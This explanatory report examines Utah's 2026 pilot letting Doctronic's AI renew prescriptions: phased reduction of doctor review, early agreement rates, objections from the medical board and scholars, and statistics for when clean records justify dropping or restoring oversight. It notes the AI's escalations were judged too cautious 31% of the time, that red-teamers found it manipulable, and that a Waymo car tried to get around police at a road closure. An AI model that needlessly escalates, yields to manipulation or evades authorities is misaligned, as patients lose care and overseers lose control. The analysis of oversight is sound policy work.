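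The AI may renew only the drugs on a list of 192, mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may abuse it). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not seem to be applied strictly, since the memo also calls for a recent blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

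A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system compares the label with Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the case is too complex, the information conflicts (for example, Surescripts shows a newer dose), or the drug may be causing a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

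The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10 per cent of cases, but that description is much closer to the contract's third phase.

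Doctronic has to measure how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it, but the contract sets no pass mark for either. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing promises that phase two won't begin until phase one has demonstrated "consistent safety", but it doesn't give a number either. The parties therefore agreed on how many patients to count, but not on which results would be bad enough to keep doctors reviewing the AI's decisions.

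### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions?

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published when the pilot was announced in January 2026, put the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed contract sets it at 250 patients, whatever drugs they take.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the state has approved the move. (The same page gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which isn't what the contract says.)

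The new rule is stricter in one respect, because a good record with allergy tablets will no longer count toward the AI's permission to renew blood thinners. The contract's list sorts the drugs into nine classes, and if those are the groups, phase one will last for at least 2,250 prescriptions.

But 250 prescriptions can be weaker evidence than one prescription for each of 250 patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If 250 prescriptions come from 150 people, the AI has dealt with only 150 medical histories, and it may make the same mistake about a patient's kidney disease at each renewal.

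### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

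| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Too cautious | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. The number matters because an observed agreement rate of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 85 to 95 per cent if there were 200 cases, while the margin would be about 1.5 points either way if there were 2,000.

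A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97 per cent of the cases where the AI recommended it. This count is generous because the second doctor saw only the doubtful cases, and so could overturn the first doctor's doubts but not the first doctor's approvals. Even so, for about 3 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, neither doctor supported renewal without further information. Most of those might have been harmless, but in phase three nearly all of them would go straight to the pharmacy.

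The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more favourable account, in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is fair only if the doctors are a good standard, and second doctors overruled about two-thirds of the first doctors' doubts, so they evidently disagree a lot about the cases that matter.

The doctors also judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. A full medical record might show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. Surescripts doesn't reliably include any of that, and a patient may not think to mention it. A doctor who reads only what the AI collected can agree with a renewal that the record would have ruled out. The state's memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free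 video appointment, but would let patients refuse both.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Using Doctronic's own analyses, it rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. But a doctor had authorised every renewal, so this safety record reflects the AI working under a doctor's review. To learn what the AI would do alone, the state has to look at the renewals that doctors stopped and work out what would have happened to those patients otherwise.

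By August the state had begun an independent review, and the pilot was still in phase one. The contract's 12-month term ended in October, but the state can extend the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the pilot and dropped two drugs, but it did not mention a formal extension or a move to phase two. As of December 2026, the public evidence for withdrawing review consists of five months of agreement rates from the company's own doctors.

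### The medical board and Michelle Mello

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody should check each time whether the dose is still right, the drug works and it clashes with anything new. They also objected to learning of the pilot only after it had started. Their chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the message to the board had been "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

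The state refused the next day. It pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, that Doctronic had to report monthly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it fell short of its safety benchmarks. That is a reasonable answer about phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when no doctor sees the renewal before the patient gets the pills. For those phases, the state could only promise to look at the evidence first.

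Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. According to a summary in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she found little evidence of how the system performed before launch and no plan for independent evaluation. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. But treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still appropriate.

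Mello also questioned who would be accountable for an error, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. According to the state's memo of 6 May, the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The state now requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or to insure themselves. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out how to divide the blame, mostly because nobody has brought them the question.

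Her other worry is scope creep, in which an institution approves a modest use of AI and then lets it grow without examining the additions as carefully. She accepts that most of the drugs on Doctronic's list are low risk. But Utah soon let a second company, Legion Health, renew some psychiatric drugs. In October the state announced three more pilots, one of which lets an AI choose acne treatments for patients who have no prescription yet. In its slides, the state also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

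Utah has responded to some of this. The state set up a joint working group with the board, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the acne reviews. The slides list Mello herself as a member of the state's advisory group. Each new company needs its own agreement, so it can't rely on Doctronic's record. Scope creep is harder to control when a system that already has permission changes gradually.

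### What a clean record supports

Suppose that doctors had found nothing wrong in the first 250 cases. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate still in play is then the solution to

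(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With n = 250, p is 1.19 per cent, or about one failure in 84 cases. A quick approximation, 3 ÷ n, gives 1.2 per cent. An AI that failed at this rate would still have a one-in-20 chance of a perfect record over the 250 cases. The result doesn't mean that the AI under review fails that often, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that it fails less often.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
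|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic's original phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (its original phases one and two) | 0.24% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

To support a claim that the AI fails no more than once in 1,000 cases, doctors would have to review nearly 3,000 cases without finding a failure. If they found one failure, they would have to review about 4,740 cases in all.

Requiring a perfect record can keep good agents under review. An AI that fails once in 5,000 cases is five times better than the one-in-1,000 standard, yet it has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. A deployer should therefore decide beforehand how many failures it will accept in how many cases. It should also count every case since the start. If it resets the count after each failure and waits for 250 clean cases in a row, an agent that fails once in 100 cases will pass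 after about 1,130 cases on average.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If she notices only half, 250 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 2.4 per cent. The figures also assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The shop's agent makes 400 refunds a day, so it could complete 250 in less than a day, but results from a quiet day in March are weak evidence of how it will perform in the week after Christmas. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum period of review as well as a minimum number of cases.

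### When another review isn't worth its price

How low the failure rate has to be depends on what a failure costs. Let L be that cost and c the cost of one review. After n clean reviews, the reviewer is probably catching no more than about three failures in every n cases, so the next review saves at most 3L ÷ n on average. It stops paying for itself when

n > 3 × L ÷ c

The reviewer's catch rate doesn't appear in this formula. If she misses half of the failures, keeping her on won't prevent those either.

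Two minutes of an employee's time costs the shop about 83 cents. If a wrong refund costs $100, the shop can stop reviewing after 360 refunds without an error. If a wrong refund costs $500, it needs 1,800.

A doctor's time costs more. At an assumed $150 an hour, two minutes of review cost $5, which is more than the $4 Doctronic charged for a renewal at launch, so the company has a financial reason to want to reach phase three. By the formula, 250 clean cases would justify dropping a $5 review only if the average failure cost less than about $417, and 1,250 cases only if it cost less than about $2,080. That much evidence might be enough for an antihistamine. For a failure that costs $50,000, such as a serious bleed, it would take 30,000 clean cases.

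A reviewer who approves everything without looking will also produce a clean record. Applying the formula to that record correctly shows that she isn't worth paying, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. Before relying on any clean record, the deployer has to know that its reviewers would have caught a failure, and the easiest way to find out is to plant a few known errors.

### Harms too rare to count

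Suppose one renewal in 5,000 involves a dangerous new drug interaction, and the AI misses a fifth of these interactions. It would then make a dangerous mistake once in 25,000 renewals. Doctors would have to review about 75,000 renewals without finding such a mistake to support a rate that low. In phase three, if Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 5 per cent of them, reviewing even 3,000 would take 30 months.

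Testers can get this evidence much faster by simulating the dangerous situation. They could write 300 simulated patients who all have such an interaction. An AI that overlooks a fifth of them would fail about 60 times, and nobody would be hurt. If it didn't fail once, the testers could conclude that it overlooks no more than about 1 per cent. Since such an interaction comes up once in 5,000 renewals, that would mean a dangerous mistake no more than once in 500,000 renewals. The conclusion depends on how realistic the simulation is, and it covers only dangers that somebody thought of.

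An outside team has made similar attacks on Doctronic's system. The state reports that the team found vulnerabilities when users deliberately try to manipulate the system, but thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

A doctor's review would miss some harms because they happen weeks later and somewhere else. A patient who bleeds on a blood thinner goes to an emergency department, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. Doctronic must report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of. To catch the rest, somebody would have to phone patients after a few months or match the renewals against hospital records.

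The other approach is to make the worst outcome less likely whatever the AI decides, which doesn't require knowing how often the AI is wrong. The state's memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list, and Doctronic has since dropped it. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memo proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and escalate if the patient reports any. It also proposed a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and up-to-date laboratory results on file.

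The amount of evidence required should also depend on how renewals work now. According to the memo, doctors often clear refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The memo cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the AI gets pills to people who would otherwise run out, waiting for 30,000 clean cases could also lead to deaths. But nobody has measured the error rate of ordinary renewals in a way that would allow a comparison, and three months into the pilot the state admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits. The memo also acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

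### Moving up and moving down

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with full review, gains freedom as evidence accumulates, and loses it if later evidence is bad. Nispel's "suggestion mode", in which an agent only proposes actions, would be the first stage. Most descriptions of such schemes cover promotion in far more detail than demotion.

Utah's newer pilots are more balanced than the Doctronic contract, with rules for restoring review as well as relaxing it. In Nolla Health's acne app, doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. They review those for the next 400 weekly, after the fact, and then check at least 10 per cent a month. Before advance review can end, the state's general conditions for pilots of this type require that doctors and the AI agree at least 95 per cent of the time and that the AI has never missed a hard stop, meaning a condition such as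 pregnancy that must block a prescription. A severe adverse event automatically brings back full review. The Doctronic contract lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it names no event that would return the AI to the previous phase.

Even a numerical pass mark can be ambiguous. Doctronic's pilot doesn't have the 95 per cent rule, but if it did, the AI would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91 per cent) and pass if a second doctor could overrule the first (97 per cent). The parties have to agree on which figure to use before they see the results.

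The number of failures that triggers demotion also has to be calculated, because even a good agent fails occasionally. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and checks 600 of the agent's refunds a month. If a single failure led to demotion, an agent that exactly met the standard would have a 45 per cent chance of being demoted each month. If demotion took three failures in a month, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. An agent whose failure rate had risen to 1 per cent would still have a 94 per cent chance of being demoted each month.

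Some failures are serious enough that the shop should act on the first one rather than wait for a third. If the agent pays a refund to a stranger's card, the shop should switch off the refund tool that day and find out why it happened, since the cause may affect every other refund. Demoting a sound agent by mistake means a few more days of approvals, which is usually much less harmful than letting a faulty agent work without review.

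Demotion can be limited to the part of an agent's work where a problem appeared. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, though they went on giving rides on city streets. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The state acted on a near miss, as Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, the company counted 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, but an average over that many ordinary miles shows very little about how a car behaves at a closed road with police in front of it.

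### Updates and new tasks

A clean record applies to the version of the agent that produced it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have judged 31 per cent of its escalations too cautious. The overcautious escalations made up about 9 of every 100 requests. If the AI began to approve such requests, they would make up roughly one in nine of its renewals, and its existing record would contain no approvals of that kind. They would also be the cases that the old version had treated as doubtful. The state said in the data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that it isn't "rushing to see that happen".

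The contract provides for regular updates and proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but it doesn't require the count to restart after a change. Restarting it after every update would be excessive when the change only corrects a spelling mistake, and an AI updated monthly would never leave phase one. The state's slides list checks for model drift (gradual changes in performance) as one idea for permanent rules.

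A deployer can often test an update without repeating all the reviews. The shop could run the new version on 3,000 past refund requests, with payments switched off, and have an employee check only the decisions that differ from the original ones. If 60 differ and each takes two minutes to check, she has two hours of work. This works less well for Doctronic, because a new version may ask different questions, which past patients can't answer. Doctronic would need to test the update on simulated patients, then have doctors approve renewals in advance again for a period.

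The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. If the shop only lowers the refund ceiling, the old record still applies. If it replaces the underlying model, it should go back to approving refunds until the comparison is done. A change in the agent's instructions falls between these two cases, but it's safer to treat it like a new model until a test shows otherwise.

A new task needs its own evidence even if the agent hasn't changed. Utah's revised threshold applies this principle to groups of drugs. Pavelle hopes eventually to add injectables, including the GLP-1 drugs that people take for diabetes and weight loss. Correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets, however many, wouldn't show whether the AI can spot a patient who shouldn't inject one of these drugs. Similarly, if the shop let its refund agent start cancelling orders, the agent might have 50,000 good refunds on record but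 no evidence that it can handle cancellations.
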